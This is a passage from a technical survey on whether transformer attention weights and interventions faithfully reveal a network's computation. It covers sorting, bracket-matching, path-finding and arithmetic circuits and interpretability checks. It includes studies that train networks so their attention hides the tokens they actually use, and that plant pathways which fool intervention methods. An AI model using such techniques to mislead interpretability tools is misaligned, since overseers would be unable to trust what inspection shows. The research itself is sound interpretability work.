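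With such a graph, a researcher could require both the positions and the features to match the solver's trace. The source feature should represent the value that the solver reads, and the target feature should represent what it writes. This would rule out a head that attends to the right number but passes on only whether it is even. Kamath and colleagues did not compare their graphs with a solver's trace. Doing so would be difficult in practice because each graph covers one prompt and some of the activity fits none of the known features. The method also explains the score for each position but does not automatically show which competing positions mattered.

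In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Haiku answers yes when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, and no when a 6 replaces the 5. They found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23, although some heads attend from the 23 to the second number, which a solver using that method would also read. At the 23, a feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the 5 or the 6. One group of heads attends more strongly when the two fit, and another group when they don't. The solver would read the same positions in both cases, so a researcher who scored only one group would find good agreement on true sums and poor agreement on false ones, or the reverse, depending on the group.

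## When attention weights misrepresent the computation

Agreement scores can be wrong in two ways. In a false match, attention follows the reference pattern, but the network doesn't use the information from those positions. In a false mismatch, the network carries out the algorithm's step, but its attention departs from the pattern.

### Constructing each error

Take the list 7, 3, 9 again, and suppose the network has written 3 and 7 and must now produce 9. A head at the output 7 puts 0.90 of its weight on the 9 and 0.10 on its own position, so its attention mass on the reference position is 0.90. But the value vector at the 9 has length 0.01, while the one at the output 7 has length 1. The 9 therefore contributes 0.009 to the head's result and the output 7 contributes 0.10, about eleven times as much, which makes the high attention mass a false match. Replacing the 9 with an 8 would hardly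 change the head's result, so if the network still gives the right answer, it must be getting the 9 some other way.

A false mismatch can occur if the first layer copies every token one place to the right. The position of the 3 then also stores a 7, the position of the 9 stores a 3, and the separator stores a 9. In the second layer, a head searches these copies for the next larger number. It reads the position of the 9 to produce 3, the position of the 3 to produce 7, and the separator to produce 9. Its attention mass on the reference positions is 0 in every row, although it picks the same numbers as the solver.

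Attention can also look the same whether or not a language model succeeds. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was otherwise very likely to say the word, its attention to the word inside the instruction averaged 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. A reference pattern that required the model to read the instruction would give successes and failures nearly the same score. However, these averages cover all heads, so they could hide differences in a few of them.

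### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began arguing about these problems in 2019, mostly over text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the most weight should also matter most by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

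To test the first expectation, Jain and Wallace measured how sensitive the prediction was to each word and how much it changed when they deleted the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by attention, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with sensitivity averaged 0.37 on film reviews but only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it was about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the recurrent layers caused the difference, because the state at each word can contain information from all the others, which is also how the false mismatch in the sorting example arises.

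To test the second expectation, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Different weights, which highlighted "was", left the prediction at 0.01. For many texts, they found weights almost as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. This was harder for patients whom the network had identified as diabetic, probably because those predictions depend on a few indicative words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of an input's importance.

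Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected that, in the second experiment, Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They therefore trained complete networks to give the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. This was harder than changing the weights separately for each text, but it worked. On film reviews, one such network had clearly different attention from the original and reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902.

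Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the attention weights contained useful information about the words. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately and can't change them. The table shows the network's F1 score with each set of attention weights.

| Task | Even weights | Original attention | Adversarial attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
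| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original attention was a much better guide than the adversarial attention on three of the four tasks. The comparison is less clear for diabetes because the adversarial network's F1 dropped to 0.690. The results are good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words. They don't show that a network's accuracy determines its attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that accurate networks with different attention exist.

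"Attention is not not Explanation" also suggests a simple check: train the same network with its attention fixed to even weights. On two news tasks, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and the paper excluded those tasks from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In a comparison with a solver, the check shows whether the task requires selective reading, but not whether a particular network relies on its attention, since a network trained with even weights may learn another method.

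### Training attention away from the right tokens

The classifiers in this dispute had no exact record of which words they should read. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, included tasks that do have one: copying a sequence, reversing it, and swapping neighbouring items. They trained recurrent networks with an extra penalty for attending to the correct input token:

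$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

Here *I* is the set of forbidden positions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 when 0.9 of the attention is on forbidden positions, and about 0.1 when only 0.1 of it is. The next table compares ordinary training with this setting.

| Task | Attention on correct token, ordinary | Accuracy, ordinary | Attention on correct token, penalised | Accuracy, penalised | Accuracy with even attention |
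|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 98.8% | 99.9% | 0.02% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| Reversing | 94.1% | 100% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| Swapping neighbours | 94.5% | 100% | 0.03% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

The reversing network is the clearest false mismatch. Its attention almost never falls on the correct token, but it is far more accurate than when attention is spread evenly across the tokens, so its attention still seems to help. Some of the penalised networks attended one or two positions away from the correct token, where the recurrent layers had already carried the information. Others put all their attention on the first position. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different workarounds.

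Another experiment confirmed that information had moved between words. Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent network to identify a person's gender from a biography while penalising attention to pronouns. When they then set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero, the network still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A network without recurrent layers fell to about 50%, because it could not move information between words before the attention layer. Its training had instead offset the small attention weights by making the pronouns' vectors much longer.

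The penalty also worked on BERT, a transformer. Attention to the pronouns from the token used for classification fell from 80.8% to below 0.001%, averaged over heads, while accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Without the pronouns, accuracy was only 72.8%. However, the penalty trained these networks to reduce attention to tokens they still used, so the experiments show that false mismatches are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

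### Nested brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar freedom in transformers trained without such a penalty. The study used bounded Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on how many can be open at once. For example, [()] is correctly nested, but ([)] is not.

The usual algorithm for matching brackets keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last entry when the matching closing bracket arrives. The last entry determines which closing bracket may come next, so in the reference pattern every position attends to the most recent bracket that is still open.

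The main theorem covers transformers with two layers. The first layer must output only the type and depth of the bracket at each position, where depth is the number of brackets open at that point. The second layer normalises the result of its attention, which removes its length and keeps its direction. No bracket's value vector may vanish in this step. Under these conditions, a network that predicts optimally on inputs of every length must satisfy a balance condition. If *o* is an opening bracket, *c* is the closing bracket that matches it, and *s*(*q*, *o*) is the query-key score when position *q* looks at *o*, then

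$$s(q, o) - s(q, c) = s(q', o) - s(q', c)$$

for any two closing brackets *q* and *q*′ that leave at least one bracket open. An opening bracket may score higher than its partner, but the difference must be the same for all these readers.

The proof uses the fact that a matched pair has no effect on which bracket may close next. Suppose we insert the same pair into a sequence β times. Before normalisation, the result of attention is

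$$v + \beta\,(u_o + u_c)$$

where *v* comes from the rest of the sequence, and *u*ₒ and *u*꜀ are the contributions of the two inserted brackets. Each contribution is the exponential of the score times the value vector. If the two contributions don't cancel, they swamp *v* as β grows. After normalisation, almost nothing remains to show which bracket is still open, and the network makes mistakes.

An optimal network must therefore have *u*ₒ + *u*꜀ = 0. For example, before the softmax divides the weights by their sum, the opening bracket could have a weight of 2 and a value vector of length 1, and the closing bracket a weight of 1 and a value vector of length 2 in the opposite direction. The lengths of the value vectors don't depend on which position is attending, so the ratio of the weights can't either. A constant ratio of weights means a constant difference in scores, which is the balance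 condition.

Wen and colleagues also prove that the condition is sufficient for a construction in which the first layer's outputs are linearly independent and the second layer has a large enough MLP. Once the matched pairs cancel, only the open brackets and the start marker remain in the sum. The MLP can then pick out the deepest bracket, so the attention weights don't have to select anything. Completely even attention satisfies the condition because all the scores are equal. With a start marker and no position information, a two-layer transformer with even attention can generate correctly nested brackets of any length. Its agreement score would be at chance level, although it finds the same open bracket as the solver.

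The restriction on the first layer makes the theorem less surprising than it sounds. In (()((), the second and fourth brackets are both opening brackets at depth 2, but only the fourth is still open. A second layer that receives only type and depth must give them equal weight, so it can't produce the solver's exact pattern. Wen and colleagues answer that a less restricted first layer would only add further solutions. They are right that unreadable solutions would still exist, but this doesn't show which solutions training will find.

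Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on new sequences of this kind, but most did not attend in the stack pattern. The researchers also compared the attention of 40 trained networks with different starting weights on the same 16 brackets, and found that their attention had little in common. The average squared difference between two attention tables was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random tables.

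The same networks did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not fully learned the solver's rule. An extra training objective that encouraged balance improved their accuracy on these long sequences without requiring the stack pattern.

Wen and colleagues argue that readable attention can also be misleading. In an almost trivial case, the final output matrix contains only zeros, so the output is always the same, however orderly the attention is. In a more realistic case, a one-layer transformer trained to copy a sequence of brackets reached over 90% accuracy, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require this, since the residual stream at each position already contains the token to copy. A researcher who expected the network to process nesting could easily take such a head as evidence that it does.

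### A match that the network uses

In another study of nested brackets, the attention did match the solver, and the network depended on it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained networks with two layers and one head, but with 20 to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of 10 to 18. The second-layer head put about 98% or more of its weight on the most recent open bracket, where evenly spread attention would have put between 1% and 2%.

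They then blocked this one link. On the four harder versions of the task, accuracy for matching brackets at least ten positions apart fell from nearly 1 by an average of 0.967. Blocking a random link lowered it by only 0.014.

Other information in the network seemed to matter much less. Simple classifiers applied to the residual stream could partly recover each bracket's depth and the distances between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the two directions that best encoded distance had no measurable effect on accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by 0.197 on average. Sharma and colleagues conclude that information can be readable in a network without affecting its predictions.

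This conclusion needs qualifying because the classifiers used the output of the last layer, and if the removal also took place there, it came after attention had been computed. When Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This information therefore seems to help determine where the head attends, even if the final prediction doesn't use it directly.

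The difference from the networks of Wen and colleagues may come from the size of the task. With two types of brackets and a maximum depth of 4, only 31 stacks are possible, including the empty one, and an MLP could plausibly learn to recognise them all from a mixture of the brackets. With 20 types and a depth of 10, about 10 trillion are possible, and reading a single bracket becomes much easier than separating a mixture. Neither study tests this explanation, and the networks also differed in training data and in how they represented position.

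One of Sharma and colleagues' networks did the reading in the first layer instead of the second, with comparable accuracy. Comparing it with a reference pattern tied to the second layer would have produced a false mismatch. They found the same variation in a small test where networks had to match a verb to its subject. In three of four networks, blocking the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance, but the fourth also used the first layer.

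### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Some false matches are easy to remove by including the value vectors in the score. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace each attention weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. If that matrix leaves lengths unchanged, the 9's share in the constructed false match falls from 90% to 8%. The same measure would also detect the network that compensated for small weights with long vectors.

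Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure against word alignments, which record which German word corresponds to which English word. They trained transformers to translate and took the German word with the highest score as the match for each English word. In the best layer, the error rate averaged over five networks was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with their measure. Choosing the right row mattered even more. Those error rates use the row from the step that receives the English word as input. With attention weights from the previous step, which produces the word, the best layer's error rate was 47.7%.

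The length of a vector doesn't show what it contains or whether later layers use it. Contributions can also cancel each other, as in the balanced bracket networks, where each bracket of a matched pair may add a long vector and get a high score although together they add nothing. The head loading that Kamath and colleagues use avoids some of these problems because it takes direction into account. Weighting by length also doesn't help when an earlier layer has moved the information, as in the constructed false mismatch, where the head really does get the 9 from the separator.

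### Combining layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduces attention rollout, which follows information back through the layers of a single pass. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives a common version. It averages the attention tables of all heads in a layer, mixes the average equally with the identity matrix *I*, and multiplies the results:

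$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own information.

In the constructed false mismatch, the output 7 attends to the separator in layer 2, and the separator attends to the 9 in layer 1. Rollout gives this path a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score for the 9 rises from 0 to 0.25. But the separator, the output 3 and the output 7 also get 0.25 each. Rollout finds the path to the 9 but can't show that the head took the 9 from the separator.

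The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that rollout assumes each layer mixes the tokens in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout therefore ignores the value vectors, and averaging the heads can hide a specialised one. It also weights attention and the residual stream equally by convention, not by measurement. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as describing how attention spreads information, not how the network's internal states change.

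Rollout may work less well in models that generate text from left to right. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with a method that changes the attention and measures the effect on the output. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, rollout had an average precision of 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for the other method. On images, rollout assigned much of its score to the last two patches, possibly because positions in these models can't attend to later ones.

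Attention flow, an alternative from the same 2020 paper, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to a later position. For a given number of layers, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is manageable for a list of 32 numbers but not for long texts. Attention flow also uses only the weights, so it can't detect a value vector near zero.

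Neither value weighting nor combining layers accounts for what the MLP blocks compute. In the bracket network with even attention, the MLP selects the open bracket, so neither correction would show which one it selected.

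## Checking a match by intervening on the network

Better scores cannot show whether a network uses what its heads read, so the researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the answers change as the reference algorithm predicts. The table lists five such checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Expected result if the match is real | What this result rules out |
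|---|---|---|
| Ablate a matched head | Answers get worse | The network ignores the head |
| Block the link to the item the solver reads | Answers get worse, and more so than after blocking another link | The head matters only because of its other reads |
| Swap in the head's output from another input | The answer changes, or stays the same, as the solver predicts | The head passes on something other than what the solver needs |
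| Replace the head's attention with the reference pattern | Answers stay right | The network needs attention that the pattern leaves out |
| Prove agreement on every input in a small set | The proof succeeds | The network and the solver differ on an untested input in the set |

### Ablating heads and blocking links

To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four possible replacements: zeros, the head's average output, random noise, and the head's output on another input (resampling). Zeros are usually unlike anything that occurs in the network's normal use. *The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as the most principled choice, because every replacement is an output that the head really produces.

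Replacing a head's output with its average can also mislead. Suppose a head outputs 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next component uses only the absolute value. Resampling the output correctly shows that its sign doesn't matter. But the average is 0, which the next component never normally receives, so using it could break the network.

Ablation can distinguish heads whose attention looks alike. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication task, two heads in its first layer have equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means even attention. Ablating one has a large effect, while ablating the other has almost none.

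Ablation removes everything a head does. A sorting head might fetch the next larger number at most positions and help detect the end of the list at another, and ablation would remove both functions. Blocking a single attention link, as in Sharma and colleagues' bracket experiment, is more specific, but it still doesn't show what information the head takes from the item it reads.

### Backup components

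Ablating a head that the network needs may change little, because other components can compensate. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", helped by three heads called name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

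To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's importance grows once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

*S* is the set of main heads, and *E* is how much ablating head *u* changes the network's output. If ablating a head changes the output by 0.02 normally and by 0.50 with *S* removed, the head scores 0.48. A head with an effect of 0.50 in both cases scores 0.

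This score ranked a documented backup above another head in 94% of possible pairs. The best standard method Gong and colleagues tried that uses only the intact network reached 67%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads with a similar effect on the output, this score's figure fell to about 40%, so the backups seem specific to the name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on when something fails. They argue that the components already push against the main signal in the intact network, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. To test this, they varied the signal gradually while four language models judged statements true or false. At a setting of λ = 1, the main neurons have their normal values. At 0 they carry no information about the verdict, and at −1 they have the values from the opposite statement.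 In this range, the contribution of another component *r* to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If own is 1 and the slope γ is −3, the component lowers the margin by 2 in the intact network, raises it by 1 when the signal is removed, and raises it by 4 when the signal is reversed. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three settings predicted results at intermediate settings fairly well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

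Although the two accounts disagree about the mechanism, both imply that a small ablation effect is weak evidence that the network does not use a matched head. It is safer to ablate all the heads matching a given step at once, then look for other heads that have become more important.

### Swapping activations

A researcher can test what a matched head passes on by copying its output from one run into another. Suppose a network sorts 7, 3, 9 in one run and 7, 3, 8 in another. After writing 3 and 7, it must write 9 in the first run and 8 in the second. The researcher copies the head's output at this point from the second run into the first. If the head supplies the next larger number, the network should now write 8. If it still writes 9, it probably gets the number some other way.

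If the network follows the solver, some swaps should also leave its answer unchanged. In a run on 7, 5, 9, the number after 7 is again 9, so the head's output from that run should work just as well. Causal scrubbing is based on such swaps. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) illustrates the method with a component that supposedly detects even inputs. If it does, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on any other should leave the answer unchanged.

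Full causal scrubbing, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it, intervenes on every connection in the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls this impractical for fairly complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially. It is also a strict test that even the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which come from networks with unusually few connections, do not fully pass.

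A head that does nothing passes every test with permitted swaps, which should leave the answer unchanged, so the researcher also needs to test swaps that should change it.

### Causal scrubbing on a path-finding network

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) used permitted swaps to test whether a transformer matched backward chaining, which finds a path by starting at the goal and working back. The transformer had six layers with one head each. It received the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

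Suppose the tree contains the edges 4→11, 11→2 and 2→9, the goal is 9, and the network is at node 4. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, and copies the goal to the position where the network predicts the next node. The head in layer 2 attends to the edge that ends at 9 and copies its start, 2. The head in layer 3 copies 11, and the head in layer 4 copies 4. The chain has now reached the current node, so the next step is 11. With *L* layers, the network can trace back *L* − 1 edges this way, which is five for this six-layer network.

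The hypothesis is therefore that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. To test the layer 3 head, Brinkmann and colleagues would take another tree that also has node 11 two edges above its goal, and copy the head's output from one run to the other. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

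Each *L* is a loss, which is lower for better predictions. If the loss is 0 normally, 3 for random guessing and 0.3 after the swap, the score is 0.9. If the swap makes the network confidently wrong, its loss can be higher than that of random guessing, which makes the score negative.

For paths of up to five steps, the swaps preserved close to 100% of performance. This is strong evidence that these heads' output depends on the node specified in the hypothesis and on little else about the tree. The test is weaker than full causal scrubbing because Brinkmann and colleagues tested each head's output rather than every connection. They also restricted the analysis to inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

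On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but it failed for the last two layers. After swaps in those two layers, the network assigned high probability to wrong answers. Brinkmann and colleagues found two further mechanisms that help explain this.

The first layers also run backward chaining from other nodes, at positions whose tokens are no longer needed, such as commas. Attention at these positions is nearly all-or-nothing, so the researchers could infer which partial path each position should hold. A classifier recovered these paths from the activations with an F1 of 0.93. Replacing the activations at these positions after layer 4 with those from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and little effect at five, but did substantial damage on longer paths.

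The heads in the last two layers also look one step ahead, which an agreement score could easily miss. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they read lowers the score of its end node and raises the score of its start node. For most nodes inside the tree, these effects roughly cancel. Leaves have no outgoing edges, so their scores can only fall. The heads skip the edges into the current node's children, so those children's scores rise if they have outgoing edges. The network therefore favours children that are not dead ends. If the reference pattern required these heads to read the edges to the current node's children, their agreement would be close to zero. The evidence for this mechanism comes from classifiers and the network's weights, so it is less secure than the evidence for backward chaining.

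### Similar accuracy, different mechanisms

Swaps can also distinguish networks that solve the same task equally well. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared small two-layer networks on associative recall. The input is a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys, such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, and the network must produce the matching value, 3. The networks included transformers and several state space models, which pass a running summary along the sequence instead of using ordinary attention.

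The intervention replaced the key in the list, here the first C, with a wrong key, and then restored the original activation at one position at the start of the second layer. If restoring the activation at the value (the 3) brings back the right answer, the first layer must have copied the key there, as the two-layer solution with an induction head requires. If restoring it at the final C brings back the right answer, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest networks, in per cent.

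| Network | Original | Key replaced | Restored at value | Restored at final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 4.8 | **100** | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | **98.5** | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | **90.3** |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | **84.7** |

Mamba and DeltaNet do somewhat worse on this task, so a second task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent, gives a clearer comparison. Mamba matched or beat every other design on the second task, but still retrieved the answer without first storing the key at the value's position.

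Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers and revised their interpretation. Each layer contains a short convolution, which mixes a position with the few before it. In nine of the ten networks that had learned associative recall to some extent, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the position just after the value. The same layer then retrieved the answer from there. Mamba also worked in two stages, but both took place within one layer, so the earlier swaps could not separate them.

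### A three-stage circuit from a formal program

To test a network against a whole program, the researcher can derive a set of swaps from it. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for adding 1 to a binary number. Their program is in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. For output digit *k*, with digits numbered from the left, it has three stages:

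$$B_k = b_k, \qquad C_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad Y_k = B_k \oplus C_k$$

*B* fetches the input digit. *C* is the carry, which is 1 only if all the digits to the right are 1 (or there are none). *Y* is 1 if exactly one of *B* and *C* is 1. For 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the output is 1100.

Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and two heads per layer on numbers of 8 to 24 digits. The networks reached perfect accuracy on held-out inputs. For each of the three variables, they then searched for a single direction in the activations that seemed to encode it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations so that swapping one direction between two inputs has the effect the program predicts. In 1011, for instance, swapping in *B* = 1 for the second digit should change that output digit from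 1 to 0.

The next table shows the share of swaps that had the predicted result for 16-digit numbers, averaged over five networks. Bold marks where the program predicts each variable will be.

| Place of the swap | Input digit *B* | Carry *C* | Output digit *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 attention | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After layer 1 MLP | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| After layer 2 attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
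| After layer 2 MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |
| Untrained network | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For 24 digits, the lowest of the three variables' best scores was still 0.95. In a one-layer transformer, which has too few stages for the program, the lowest was only 0.61. When Lu and colleagues replaced the program's last stage with a wrong rule, the score for *Y* fell to 0.52 with AND and 0.54 with OR. Simple classifiers identified all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the classifiers' directions worked only 68% to 82% of the time.

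Lu and colleagues conclude that the trained transformers implement the circuit. The results for *B* and *C* support this better than the result for *Y*. After the last MLP, the network is one simple step from its answer, so almost any network that answers correctly would have a direction there that controls the output. The wrong-rule controls mainly confirm that the network computes the right function, which its accuracy already shows.

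The evidence for the carry is limited for the leading digits. With 16 digits, only two of the 65,536 possible inputs produce a carry into the first digit, so every pair of inputs that differ in this carry includes one of those two.

The study also doesn't test which positions the heads read. The program assigns the carry to the MLP, but an MLP works on one position at a time, so the attention before it must have gathered information about all the lower digits. A reference pattern that listed only the program's explicit read, from output digit *k* to input digit *k*, would leave out the reads of those lower digits.

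### Swaps that create unfamiliar states

A swap can combine activations that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations of some kind lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found shifts away from normal activations with three common methods, including DAS. These shifts are harmless if they don't affect what later layers compute. But they may also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, which could happen to produce the predicted answer.

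Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to see how often this happens. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. They used DAS to search for the direction that controls whether a model writes "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that are easiest to detect, between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Measuring the distance from a swapped activation to its nearest normal neighbour did not help identify these swaps, which on this task tended to be closer to normal activations than the other successful swaps.

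A better test was to limit later neurons to the values they take in normal runs and measure how much of the answer disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The danger therefore seems small for simple swaps and larger when an optimiser searches for one that works.

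*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the mapping between them can take any form. The paper also reports near-perfect swap results even in untrained networks. Lu and colleagues allowed only a rotation and a single direction, and their untrained networks scored at chance, so this objection doesn't apply to their result. Their trained networks could still contain a hidden pathway.

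### Replacing a head's attention

The researcher can also overwrite a head's attention table with the reference pattern and leave the rest of the network alone. This tests whether the pattern contains everything the network uses from the head's attention. It doesn't test what information the head moves between positions, because the network still computes the values.

Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with the programs they had synthesised to imitate them, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, by as little as 16% on average. They report an overlap of up to 99% between programs and attention, but the average over all heads was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%).

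Replacing a head did less damage when its overlap with the program was higher. This may be because the programs capture what the heads do, or because many heads mostly attend to the first token, which makes them easy to imitate and often easy to do without. Comparing replacement with removal of the same heads helps to separate these explanations. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, removing heads always did more damage than replacing them with their programs. In TinyLlama, the two did equal damage until about a quarter of the heads were gone, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that these first heads were largely attention sinks. Programs of the wrong type did far more damage than removal, raising perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads.

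Replacing 30% to 40% of the models' heads with programs caused no significant drop in performance on question-answering tests. But GPT-2 did about as well when the same heads were removed instead, up to roughly half of them, so its results on these tests provide little evidence about how well the programs match the heads.

Attention sinks also make it harder to replace a head's attention with a solver's pattern. In the first sorting table, the head put 0.58 of its weight on the start marker and 0.35 on the 9. A pattern with a weight of 1 on the 9 would make the 9's contribution almost three times as large as the network normally receives. A fairer replacement would leave 0.58 on the start marker and put only the remaining 0.42 on the 9.

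### Proving agreement on a small domain

All these checks use samples of inputs. For a small enough circuit, an automatic prover can cover a whole set. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, does this for two tasks: choosing the quotation mark or the bracket that closes an open one. The prover checks four properties:

- The circuit chooses the same token as a reference program on every input in the set.
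- Removing any link between components changes the choice on at least one input.
- Irrelevant changes to the input never change the choice.
- No disturbance of the final activations below a certain size changes the choice.

In a network with about 8,000 parameters, circuits of three and six links passed all four tests on 128 inputs each. Running all 128 inputs would have been enough to check agreement. The prover is more useful for checking disturbances, because there are infinitely many of them. In a circuit without normalisation, the largest safe disturbance to each number in the final activations is the winning token's margin over the competing token, divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights. With a margin of 3 and a sum of 200, this limit is 0.015.

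The method did not transfer easily to a network the size of GPT-2 small. Circuits that had been perfect on the inputs used to find them kept failing on a few new ones. A bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and its successor got 255 of 256. The first circuit to get every new prompt right kept all 144 heads.

To build a circuit that could be verified, Somani removed the network's normalisation steps, replaced the attention of selected heads with short programs, and retrained the network. When retraining could change the whole network, the network recovered the right answers but no longer depended on the programs. Somani then froze everything except the parameters that carry information through the program heads. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three links and one program head, and the prover confirmed all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

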